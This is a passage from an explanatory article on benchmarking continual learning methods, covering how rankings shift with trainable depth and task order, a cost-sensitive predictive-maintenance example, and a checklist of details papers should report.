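| Learning without Forgetting | 62% | 75% | 80% |
| Synaptic Intelligence | 57% | 62% | 63% |
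| Online EWC | 52% | 62% | 65% |
| Gradient Episodic Memory (GEM) | 52% | 57% | 71% |

The same two methods ranked highest however many of the network's blocks were trainable. GEM tied for last when only the last block was trainable but ranked third when the whole network was. On MNIST, online EWC scored 98% and GEM 96% with one trainable block, but with all eight trainable, online EWC scored 89% and GEM 95%.

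Some of the reversals probably come from chance, because several methods had almost the same accuracy and could easily change places if the experiment were repeated. Iordache and colleagues also kept the same hyperparameters at every depth. A penalty that suits one trainable block may be too weak or too strong for eight, so, as they acknowledge, the results don't separate the effect of depth from that of tuning. Freezing layers with random weights is also unusual, since people normally freeze layers that have already learned something useful.

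Task order mattered much more on some datasets than on others. On CIFAR-100, the standard deviation across the 11 orders was never more than about two points. On QMNIST, another set of handwritten digits, Synaptic Intelligence averaged 79% with three trainable blocks, with a standard deviation of nearly 13 points. If only one order had been tested, Synaptic Intelligence could have scored almost as well as the best method or far worse. On Fashion-MNIST, the ranking of methods barely changed with depth for some orders but changed a lot for others.

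### Scoring by the cost of mistakes

All these comparisons score methods by accuracy, which counts every mistake equally. *Cost-Sensitive Learning for Predictive Maintenance* (2018) argues that models that predict equipment failures should be scored on the actual costs of the application, including those of downtime, false alarms and replacing parts too early.

Suppose ten machines out of 1,000 are about to fail. A missed failure costs $10,000 and an unnecessary inspection costs $500. Model A finds eight of the failures and raises 20 false alarms, while model B finds six and raises two.

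| Model | Accuracy | Cost of mistakes at $500 per false alarm | Cost at $3,000 per false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97.8% | $30,000 | $80,000 |
| B | 99.4% | $41,000 | $46,000 |

When inspections cost $500, model B is more accurate but model A is cheaper. When they cost $3,000, model B is both more accurate and cheaper. A continual learner that forgets a rare but expensive kind of failure could lose little accuracy and still cost a factory a lot of money.

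The results of industrial tests also depend on the order in which products and conditions change. *InCLAD* (2026), a benchmark for finding defects in photographs of manufactured goods, tests several continual learning methods on different datasets and task orders. It finds that performance depends on the structure of the data stream as well as on the defect detector. Its public datasets only partly reflect how cameras, products and conditions vary on real production lines, so a factory would still need to test a method on its own data.

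### What a paper has to report

Readers can check a comparison only if the paper gives enough detail about the conditions behind it:

- The data used for tuning, and the number of settings tried for each method. FOSTER and MEMO lost their lead over DER when the tuning and test data differed.
- The computing allowed at each stage, including extra passes through old networks. Distillation's gap to plain replay on the landmark stream was 3.9 points with one budget and 11.4 with another.
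- The size of everything stored, including saved and pretrained networks. iCaRL gained eight points when it could use the space that DER spends on old networks.
- The number of passes through each task's data. BiC fell from 54.1% to 6.0% in the single-pass test.
- The way classes form tasks, and whether the learner gets task labels. RanPAC dropped from second place to eleventh when tasks mixed unrelated classes.
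- The layers that can change, and their starting weights. GEM rose from a tie for last place to third on CIFAR-100 when the whole network could learn.
- The number of task orders and the spread of results across them. The standard deviation for Synaptic Intelligence was under three points in some tests and nearly 13 in another.
- The exact version of each method and its code. Two different methods are called DER, and ER-AML lost six points when Li and colleagues reproduced it.
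- The cost of each kind of mistake, if the paper recommends a method for a particular use. In the maintenance example, the price of an inspection decided which model was better.
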